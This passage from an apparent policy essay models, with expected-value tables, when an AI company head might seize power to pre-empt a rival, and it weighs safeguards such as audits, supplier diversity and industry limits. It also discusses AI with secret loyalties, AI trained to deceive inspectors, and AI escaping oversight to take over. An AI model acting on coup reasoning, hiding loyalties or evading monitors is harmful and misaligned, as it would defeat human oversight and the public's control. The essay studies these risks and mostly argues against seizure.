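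These numbers are favourable to the head of the company, because they are based on the assumption that he would govern almost as well as everyone governing together and nine times as well as his rival.

### When seizing beats waiting

Let q now be the chance that the rival tries to seize power, r the chance that it succeeds if it tries, and s the chance that he succeeds if he moves first. If he waits, the rival takes over with probability qr, and he loses 90 of his 100 points. So waiting is worth 100 − 90qr on average, and seizing is worth 90s. Seizing is better only if

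s > (100 − 90qr) / 90.

Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of trying to seize control and would succeed half the time. Waiting is then worth 91 and seizing is worth at most 90, so he should wait even if his own attempt is certain to succeed. The same is true whenever the rival's overall chance of taking power (qr) is below one in nine, or about 11%.

If a rival is certain to try to seize control and has a 50% chance of succeeding, the value of waiting falls to 55, and the head of the company should seize control if his own chance of success is above 61%. If the rival is 80% likely to try and certain to succeed, waiting is worth only 28, and a chance above 31% is enough.

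The table also shows what happens if he rates his own rule at 50 or 120 instead of 90.

| Chance the rival tries (q) | Chance it then succeeds (r) | Waiting is worth | Chance of success needed if own rule = 50 | If own rule = 90 | If own rule = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | Never enough | Never enough | 83% |
| 20% | 50% | 91 | Never enough | Never enough | 76% |
| 100% | 25% | 77.5 | Never enough | 86% | 65% |
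| 100% | 50% | 55 | Never enough | 61% | 46% |
| 80% | 100% | 28 | 56% | 31% | 23% |

About half of the coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. If his own attempt had the same odds, a company head who rates his own rule at 90 should seize power only in the last case, where the rival is very likely to try and certain to succeed.

A chief who rates his own rule above shared power should seize control even when he has no rival, if his chance of success is above 83%. Fear of a rival makes him quicker to act, but it isn't his reason for acting. He can check this by setting q to zero and seeing if he still wants to act. Someone who has stopped trusting the "good guys", as Kokotajlo has, might rate his own side's rule at 50, and then only the last case could justify a seizure.

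The calculation also gives him only two choices, seizing control or doing nothing, so he could choose badly even if he got every probability right. Suppose he could halve the rival's chance of success by warning his board, the government and other labs, or by joining a coalition with them. If the rival is certain to try, r falls from 50% to 25%, the value of waiting rises from 55 to 77.5, and he would now need an 86% chance of success for seizing control to score higher. With a 70% chance, seizing control (63 points) beats doing nothing (55 points), but warning others or joining a coalition (77.5 points) beats both.

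A warning can also alert the rival, which is why Beria's colleagues kept quiet. But a rival company has no secret police, so an AI company head who reports it to the authorities risks much less than they did.

The result also depends heavily on scoring a failed attempt as 0. If failure simply put him back where he started, he should try whenever the rival's overall chance of taking power was above 11%, however poor his own odds. If failure scored 20 points, the 61% in the table would drop to 50%. A company head who expects his AI systems to do the work quietly may think he could hide a failed attempt, so he may be more tempted than a general who has to send soldiers into the streets.

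### Whether anyone is far enough ahead

The company head's chance of success depends partly on how far his AI is ahead of everyone else's. AI Futures gave its fictional chief a large lead because it thinks a single group would find it harder to act against the government and the public if several teams were close in capability. In late 2026 the leading teams were very close, at least in the models they had released.

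On 9 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index kept by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. When the firm launched a new version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's best model 50. Three weeks later a Google model scored 60. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which makes about 62. Only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

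The ranking of models also depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 at running scientific research tasks and controlling robots. It also came first on a benchmark that *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes as covering the work where frontier AI is most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A company head who wanted to believe the company was ahead could probably find a test to support that belief.

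Leads have also become short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its index for about a year after March 2023. No later model has led for as long, and the second-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

Companies that publish their models' weights, the files needed to run them, aren't far behind either. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a 93-day lead means completing tasks about 1.8 times as long. The gap is wider in hacking, which probably matters more to someone planning a seizure. Open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind there, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

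These comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The head of a lab can see his own unreleased model but only his rivals' public ones. If every lab keeps its best model private for six months, each lab will look six months ahead to its own head, even though all of them are level.

Labs rarely share the figures that would correct this mistake. When OpenAI published its internal record of how well its base models predict text, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the decision took some thought because the record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures. But he notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on the second stage of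 training, when models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. So neither company could tell from these figures alone how far ahead or behind it was.

A small lead could still grow quickly if AI took over AI research, as Davidson fears. But a company head who expects his own lead to grow this way has little reason to rush to seize control, because he will have a better chance of succeeding later.

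### Preparing can create the threat

So far q has been a fixed number, which assumes that the rival's plans don't depend on his. But if the rival notices him preparing, it has the same reason to be afraid that he has.

Suppose the rival is 20% likely to try to seize control and would succeed half the time, while the company head would succeed 75% of the time. Waiting is worth 91 points and seizing control is worth 67.5, so he should wait. He prepares to seize control anyway, to have the option. The rival finds out, becomes frightened, and is now 80% likely to try. Waiting is then worth only 64 points, so the company head should seize control. His calculations were correct both times, but preparing reduced the value of his best choice from 91 points to 67.5.

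Preparing to strike would make more sense if the head of the company expected a clear warning before the rival acted. Suppose he were certain to learn in time whether the rival would try to seize control. If the rival never noticed his preparations, they would gain him 2.5 points on average, because he would strike only in the 20% of cases where the rival was going to try. If it did notice, he would end up with 74 points instead of 91. On these numbers, preparing is better only if the chance that the rival notices is below about 13%. Keeping a plan that secret seems hard in a company full of engineers who move between labs, though he might manage it if he relied on AI systems instead of engineers.

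### When there are many contenders

When several companies and governments are in the race, the head of an AI company has more rivals to fear, but more rivals could also stop him. Suppose he has four, each 20% likely to try to take power and 50% likely to succeed if it does. The chance that at least one takes power is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Waiting is then worth about 69, and he needs a 77% chance of success for striking first to be as good. But if he and his four rivals were equally strong and all tried at once, each would have at most a 20% chance.

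If the head of an AI company were certain that one of his rivals would succeed, waiting would be worth only 10, and an 11% chance of success would be enough for him to try. Believing that a takeover is inevitable can therefore justify even an attempt that will probably fail, so he should check that belief most carefully.

### Several labs misreading the same rivals

Each company head's mistakes become more dangerous when several heads can act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any one member of a group can do something that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the group will act too often, because the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the value of acting. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles a problem with auctions, where the winner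 may have paid too much, which Armstrong (2016) also describes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly deciding that a harmful action is worth taking, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five labs are watching each other, and none is planning to seize anything. The signs they see are ambiguous, such as a team that has stopped publishing, an unexplained purchase of chips, or a rumour about what another chief said at dinner. Each lab has an independent 10% chance per year of misreading these signs so badly that it strikes first. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, in one year and about 79% over three years. To bring the group's one-year risk down to 10%, each lab's chance would have to fall to about 2%.

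Bostrom and colleagues use a slightly different model, in which each person estimates an action's value with some random error. If the action is moderately harmful (its true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero), one person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 50%.

In their model, everyone wants what is best for all and is as likely to be too cautious as too bold. They also assume that the action is equally good whoever takes it. But each lab tends to think that its own rule would be better than the others', so the labs' errors probably lean towards action.

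Their formula assumes that people make errors independently. If all five labs hear the same false rumour, they will tend to be wrong together, which lowers the chance that at least one strikes but raises the chance that several do.

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. This led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

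The head of an AI company can allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that he assume he is the most alarmed of all the people who could act, then reassess the evidence given that the others are holding back. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should do so if he estimates the value of acting at anything above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for one above 1.

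"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when several people could each take an action that affects them all, they should share information, lower their confidence in their own judgment or defer to the group, for instance by obeying existing laws. The law already forbids the head of a company to seize power, so the principle gives them another reason to obey it. The principle helps less between countries, because each may follow its own laws and still act alone.

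The main objection is that some people who acted alone turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that we may remember successes better than failures, and that the group whose opinion counts could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the leak.

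I think a more important difference between Ellsberg's case and a seizure is that Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to judge the war for itself. A company head who seizes power takes decisions away from the public, and if he is wrong, nobody can correct him.

### Whether the AI would obey him

The head of an AI company who plans a coup with AI has to trust the AI, just as a general has to trust his officers. AI Futures suggests that this could deter him, since he can't check whether the AI is loyal to him.

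Seizing control is worth less to the head of an AI company if his AI might not do what he wants once it has taken power. Suppose a rival is certain to try and would succeed half the time, so that the head of the company needs a 61% chance of success to justify striking first. If there is an 80% chance that his AI will do what he wants, and a seizure after which it doesn't is worth 0 to him, he needs a 76% chance that the seizure itself will work. If the chance that his AI will do what he wants is only 60%, even a seizure that is certain to work isn't worth attempting.

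Few people are better placed to judge this than the heads of the leading labs, and they don't express that kind of confidence. Kaplan, whose company makes the highest-ranked model, cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. (Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals that its developers intend.)

A plotter would also make his AI harder to trust. He would have to train it to hide its loyalties and pass tests dishonestly, and an AI that can deceive every inspector for him can deceive him too. He might also have to follow plans that he didn't fully understand and couldn't show to anyone else.

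### If AI itself might take over

The best argument for seizing control is the danger that AI escapes human control altogether, partly because labs are racing and don't have time to be careful. If one person won early, the race would end, and that person could take as long as necessary to make AI safe. This argument applies even if no human rival is wicked.

Forethought researchers have written that preventing coups would be important even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a reader drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that if a human takeover loses 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover loses nearly all of it, a human takeover is an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%. The reader also thought that most people who have studied the question put the chance higher than that.

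The head of the company rates an AI takeover at about 0 and a human takeover, including his own, at about 90, on a scale where a future with no takeover is worth 100. If the chance of an AI takeover is 15%, waiting is worth 85, so a seizure that was certain to work would be better, at about 90.

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the report, agreed with part of this. He would expect a much lower risk of AI takeover after a successful coup, partly because the race within that country would be over. The coup would also be evidence that AI was safe, since the AI would have been able to take over a country but would have handed the power to the person who asked for it.

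But Finnveden didn't think the coup itself would make the world safer. A plotter has to trust his AI to seize power, and he can't easily use people to keep it under control because most people oppose the plot. If the AI is secretly disobedient, the plot gives it an excellent opportunity to take over. If it is obedient, AI was probably not going to take over anyway. So coups would mostly succeed in worlds that would have been safe from AI takeover without them.

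Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI is obedient and a 30% chance that it only appears to be. If nobody seizes power, people keep watching the AI and catch half of the disobedient cases in time. The chance of an AI takeover is then 15%, and waiting is worth 85. To seize power, the head of the company has to stop people from watching, so he loses everything if his AI is disobedient. A seizure is therefore worth 90 × 0.7, or 63, and waiting is better, although he should seize power by the reader's rule. Even if people could never catch a disobedient AI, waiting would be worth 70, still more than a seizure.

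The argument for seizure is stronger if today's AI is obedient but a race would produce later systems that aren't. Suppose the head of a company is 95% sure that his current AI is obedient, and thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will take over if the race continues. Waiting is worth 70 and a successful seizure is worth 85.5 on average, so he should try to seize control if his chance of success is above 82%. I think this is the strongest form of the argument, and someone who holds these beliefs isn't foolish. But if a negotiated slowdown would halve the risk, waiting would be worth 85, and he would need a chance of success above 99%.

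The head of an AI company would also need AI strong enough to take over a country but simple enough for him to trust. An earlier, weaker system would be easier to trust but would leave him dependent on soldiers and officials, who can refuse.

Another participant doubted that even a successful coup would lower the remaining risk much, because the race between countries would continue and would probably still be reckless. A disobedient AI might also keep using the new ruler for a while and take over later. Finnveden replied that AI would have to be very capable for a coup to be possible, so a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race as well. He accepted that this wouldn't hold if the race were very tight. It was fairly tight in December 2026, when a Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American one.

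The race could also intensify before anyone won. If people believe that one person can use AI to take over, they will expect the winner to gain far more and the losers to lose far more, so everyone will have more reason to hurry.

A related argument is that if AI made it cheap to build weapons that nobody could defend against, somebody would need a great deal of power to stop most people from having the most powerful AI. This is a serious reason to have few such systems, but not for one person to control them, since a legislature could set their goals. A company head who seized power would also be removing the people best placed to share that control.

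All of these calculations give a human ruler 90 points, a score Davidson disputes. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, he argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that someone who would seize power for a small group is likely to be self-obsessed and ruthless. Forethought compares the average human who would seize power with the average AI that would, since most humans and perhaps most AI systems never would. Davidson acknowledges that a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat people.

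If he is right, the head of an AI company should be wary of his own estimate of 90. He may be an exception, but most people who seized power presumably thought they were. If the strongest version of the argument uses 70 instead of 90, a successful seizure is worth 66.5, less than the 70 he would get by waiting.

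## What would reduce the fear of a rival's seizure?

The head of an AI company who holds off on seizing control still has to worry that a rival won't. Laws, contracts and inspections can make waiting safer for him. Some lower the chance that any seizure would work, some let him see what his rivals are doing, and some give him better reasons to believe their promises.

### Making a seizure harder to carry out

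Forethought researchers want AI developers to prohibit their systems from helping with coups, and to invite several independent groups to test whether the systems comply. An AI that helps build other AI would refuse to give its successors secret loyalties. Security would have to guard against the company's own senior executives as well as foreign spies, since an executive who could use a copy without safeguards could ignore the rules. Companies would also share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups.

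One proposal is that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. That limit might have to be low, because Davidson has suggested that 10% of an army's AI systems could be enough if the rest did nothing. With four equal suppliers, each would provide 25%, so a plotter who corrupted one supplier could win if the other systems stood by. Having several suppliers is therefore good protection only if the other systems would defend the constitution, or at least obey people defending it.

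Forethought researchers admit that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these protections, but they argue that he couldn't remove all of them alone. Government oversight, for example, doesn't depend on a chief executive's consent, and a supplier can build its terms of service into the AI itself. The researchers hope that removing the opportunity would prevent most attempts. This is more convincing for opportunists than for a frightened leader, who may try to create an opportunity. But the same protections would also bind his rival, so he would have less to fear.

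They argue that even the most powerful leaders would have good reason to want these protections if they chose behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing a society's rules without knowing what position you will hold in it. Here, leaders don't know who would end up in power if nothing prevented a coup.

Suppose five groups are equally likely to take over, and one of them certainly will unless there are protections. The company head in the previous section gave 100 points to shared power, 90 to his own rule and 10 to a rival's. For him, going without protections is then worth 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 points. He would prefer it to shared power only if he rated his own rule above 460.

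This argument gets weaker as a leader becomes more confident that he would be the one to take over. If his chance of taking over is 60%, he needs to rate his own rule only above 160 to prefer no protections, and if it is 90%, only above 110. Leaders should therefore find it easiest to agree on protections while nobody is far ahead, as seems to be the case among the leading labs in late 2026.

### One AI project or several

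If several developers are about equally strong, each has less to gain by moving first. The main objection is that more projects may intensify the race and leave less time for safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having a single project with having several.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Regulation could slow the race without a merger. Competition also does some good, because it gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in telling this story,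 but it is a plausible account of how good habits spread.

A single Western project would have an unclear effect on the race with China. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might pool its own resources, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to hold the Americans back. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause. The project would have fewer places to break into, but it would be a more valuable target.

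The clearest difference between a single Western AI project and several competing ones is that a single project would concentrate more power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to discover secret loyalties in its AI, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work more closely with the President. Its designers could add checks and balances, but its leaders could drop them later, whereas a company can't simply decide to stop having competitors. Forethought researchers guessed that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, though they were very unsure.

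Their guess was based partly on the idea that regulation could limit the race between Western companies. Two years later, Amodei was still outlining what such a law might contain, and employees of the leading companies had petitioned the government because they thought no lab could slow down alone. The case for several projects now looks weaker than it did in 2024, although a single project is no safer from a coup.

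### Protecting the ability to respond

How much people fear being struck first depends partly on what they would have left afterwards. Schelling (1960) explained in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that measures against surprise attack try to make each side's ability to retaliate more secure. A force that can survive an attack doesn't have to strike quickly to avoid destruction. It is better still if neither side's weapons can destroy the other's, because a sudden attack then gains nothing. Schelling compared this to an exchange of hostages and thought that cooperating with an enemy in this way could improve a country's own defences.

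In the earlier example of two sides deciding whether to strike, an 11% chance of attack was enough to justify striking first. If a side that waited and was hit ended up with 30 points instead of none, the threshold would rise to 33%.

Within a country, the ability to respond means being able to reverse a seizure after it has begun, as South Korea's National Assembly did in 2024. A legislature that relied on the plotter's AI for its communications and security might not have managed that. Forethought's proposals would help because they would share advanced AI among independent groups and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

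A tool for stopping a coup may also be useful for staging one. Schelling could favour weapons that were good for retaliation and poor for a first strike, but AI that can find the weak points in a network can help either to repair them or to break in. Each extra group with access might also misuse the AI or let someone steal it.

### Knowing what rivals are doing

Kokotajlo once opposed openness about AGI but now wants a good deal of it. In his AI Futures Project essay, he suggests that once a company's AI passes a set level, the company should publish its internal models' best scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally. The company would also publish its reasoning for why its AI is safe and let employees criticise that reasoning in public without asking permission. Chief executives would promise not to build AGI in secret.

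Amodei wants the law to require every frontier AI company to admit outside evaluators on the terms Anthropic has already accepted. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Evaluators inside a company can notice what test scores don't show, such as who gives orders to the most powerful systems.

Forethought researchers want auditors to look for secret loyalties in AI models, their training data and the code that trains them. They expect such loyalties to be very hard to find, but even an unreliable audit can reduce a rival's fear. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a competitor's AI is secretly loyal to its chief, and an auditor would catch half of such cases and never raise a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. If a second auditor with a different but equally good method also finds nothing, it falls to about 6%. It would fall much less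 if the second auditor used the same method as the first.

Employees can also report what they see. If the President is already in on the secret, as Kokotajlo expects, they also need a route to Congress or the courts. But as AI takes over more of the work, there may be no employee who knows. Kokotajlo thinks AGI projects will have to settle whether an AI should alert the government or the public if the people in charge have been corrupted. An AI that did this could have exposed Reeves, but a false alarm might frighten a rival into acting.

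The main objection to openness is that it may reveal that a rival is close to a decisive lead, and so hasten an attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is about to gain such a lead, and would attack if it thought the chance was above 50%. If it learns nothing more, it doesn't attack. If it can see everything, it attacks only if the rival really is about to pull ahead, a 30% chance. But a more nervous government with the same estimate, which would attack at anything above 20%, is certain to attack if it learns nothing more, so openness cuts the chance of an attack from 100% to 30%. Openness therefore helps when governments are already frightened enough to attack, but can do harm when they are calmer.

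OpenAI's published record of how well its base models predict text might alarm a competitor who had assumed steady progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. At the new rate, OpenAI gains about as much in seven weeks as it used to gain in a year.

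Kokotajlo no longer expects openness to make rivals race much harder, and he says a company's argument for why its AI is safe does little to speed up a rival. That suggests disclosing information about control first, such as who can give orders to an AI and which orders it will refuse. This information can reassure a rival without revealing how close anyone is to AGI.

### Threats, rewards and a cartel

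Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways for a state to discourage attacks on its AI projects. It can make an attack unlikely to succeed by hiding, strengthening and duplicating its facilities. It can threaten to punish the attacker. Or it can reassure its rival, for example through joint projects or openness about its plans, so that peace looks better than an attack.

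All three have drawbacks. Protection costs money in advance, slows the work, and may be useless if the attacker can find one weak point. Threats may not deter someone who expects to commit sabotage without being identified. Reassurance is hard when a rival is already suspicious, because it will notice whatever fits its suspicions. The approaches also conflict with each other. A state could reassure a rival by leaving its own data centres open to attack, which fits the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, but it would have to give up some protection.

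Mueller finds a few measures that help without much conflict. Backup facilities and better ways of tracing an attacker don't threaten anyone. He also advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its military power. The country would lose very little by this restraint, and it would weaken the belief that makes rivals afraid. But he points out that companies have strong reasons to oversell AGI, because they want investment.

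He thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. This helps with the commitment problem while each side still needs something from the other, but a side so far ahead that it needs nothing from its rival can stop providing the rewards.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, think ordinary arms control won't work for AI. Military and civilian AI look so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's secrets to tell them apart. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can visit a power station without learning much about the country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special chips, separate networks or a digital watermark.

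Governments have created this kind of difference before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar sites. By the 1970s they had moved their long-range missiles into underground silos and kept their space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe also point to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for nuclear exports and impose stricter ones on outsiders. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI companies to join a cartel for commercial benefits such as government contracts and access to markets.

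The cartel proposal depends on three conditions, given in a footnote: a secret lead must not last long, cheating must not gain much, and the first country to reach AGI must not get a massive ability to eliminate its adversaries. People who fear a seizure usually believe these conditions don't hold. A cartel might keep fairly calm governments calm, but it offers little to a government that already thinks the winner will take everything. It would also do little to prevent a coup at home, since an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system it sold for civilian use.

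### The proposals of late 2026

In late November 2026 Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits on their models. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki suggested measuring models by how well they predict text. A week later Altman and Brockman asked for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for proof of sufficient safeguards before labs go further.

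The proposal directly addresses the fear of a rival's lead, because nobody could pull far ahead if every lab kept to the same limit. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, thought OpenAI's proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits, presumably because each limit disappears once a lab says its safeguards are good enough. It therefore matters a great deal who judges the safeguards. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get all the leading developers to agree.

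Kaplan welcomed the offer to work together but doubted the measure. He thinks it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which has alignment problems of its own. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Two labs could therefore both respect the limit and still be far apart in capability, so a lab couldn't conclude that it was safe because its rival was complying.

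Without waiting for an agreement, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead.

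Anthropic's six-week delay probably slows AI progress by much less than six weeks. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If that is right, Anthropic has probably also given up much less than six weeks of its lead, so a rival has less reason to feel reassured. The delay is still a useful example, since a company in a close race chose to hold back before anyone forced it to.

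Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. Such waits seem better aimed at the fear of a rival pulling away, because they slow the process by which a leader could extend its lead. According to the AI Futures Project's model, 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept them up as AI progress accelerated. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

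American rules wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland wants an international agreement because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more time than the American lead would allow. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping export controls, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help with a false alarm, but it can't ease a government's fear of where its rival will be in two years.

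### When the safeguard is the leader's own allies

A leader can also seize control while claiming to prevent a seizure. Suppose a president fears that the head of an AI company is planning a coup. He could appoint his former aides to run the company's most powerful systems, put those systems under his office's control and keep the arrangement secret. Or he could require the company to admit auditors, send their findings to both parties in Congress, and buy the government's AI from several suppliers. Either plan would make it harder for the company head to take over, but only the second would also make it harder for the president to do so.

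An outsider can therefore ask whether a measure limits the person who proposes it. Beria's colleagues limited themselves when they broke up his ministry, which is some evidence that they wanted protection from each other as well as from him. A chief executive gives something up if he accepts security that would stop him from using an unguarded copy of his own AI, but he gains power over others if he applies that security only to them.

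It also matters who chooses the overseers and who can dismiss them. If three independent overseers each have a 10% chance of going along with a coup, the chance that all three would is one in a thousand. With the same formal structure, three overseers whom the leader picked for their loyalty might all go along.

Outsiders should also look at what the rules allow a leader to do, not only at what he says he will do. Musk said in 2017 that his control of OpenAI would soon fade, but the rules he proposed didn't guarantee it. Outsiders should also ask whether the leader would accept the same arrangement with his opponent in his place, which puts him back behind the veil of ignorance. If he argues that the rules are safe only in his own hands, outsiders have reason to worry.

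None of these tests proves bad intentions. Elected leaders often lawfully appoint people they trust, and a leader may sincerely believe that only his allies would resist a coup. He might even be right about his opponents. But his successor will inherit whatever powers he has collected, and may use them for other purposes.

Real safeguards can also be withdrawn. Anthropic chose to let evaluators in, so it could in principle send them away just when they had found a problem. Amodei's proposed law would take that choice away from Anthropic and its competitors.
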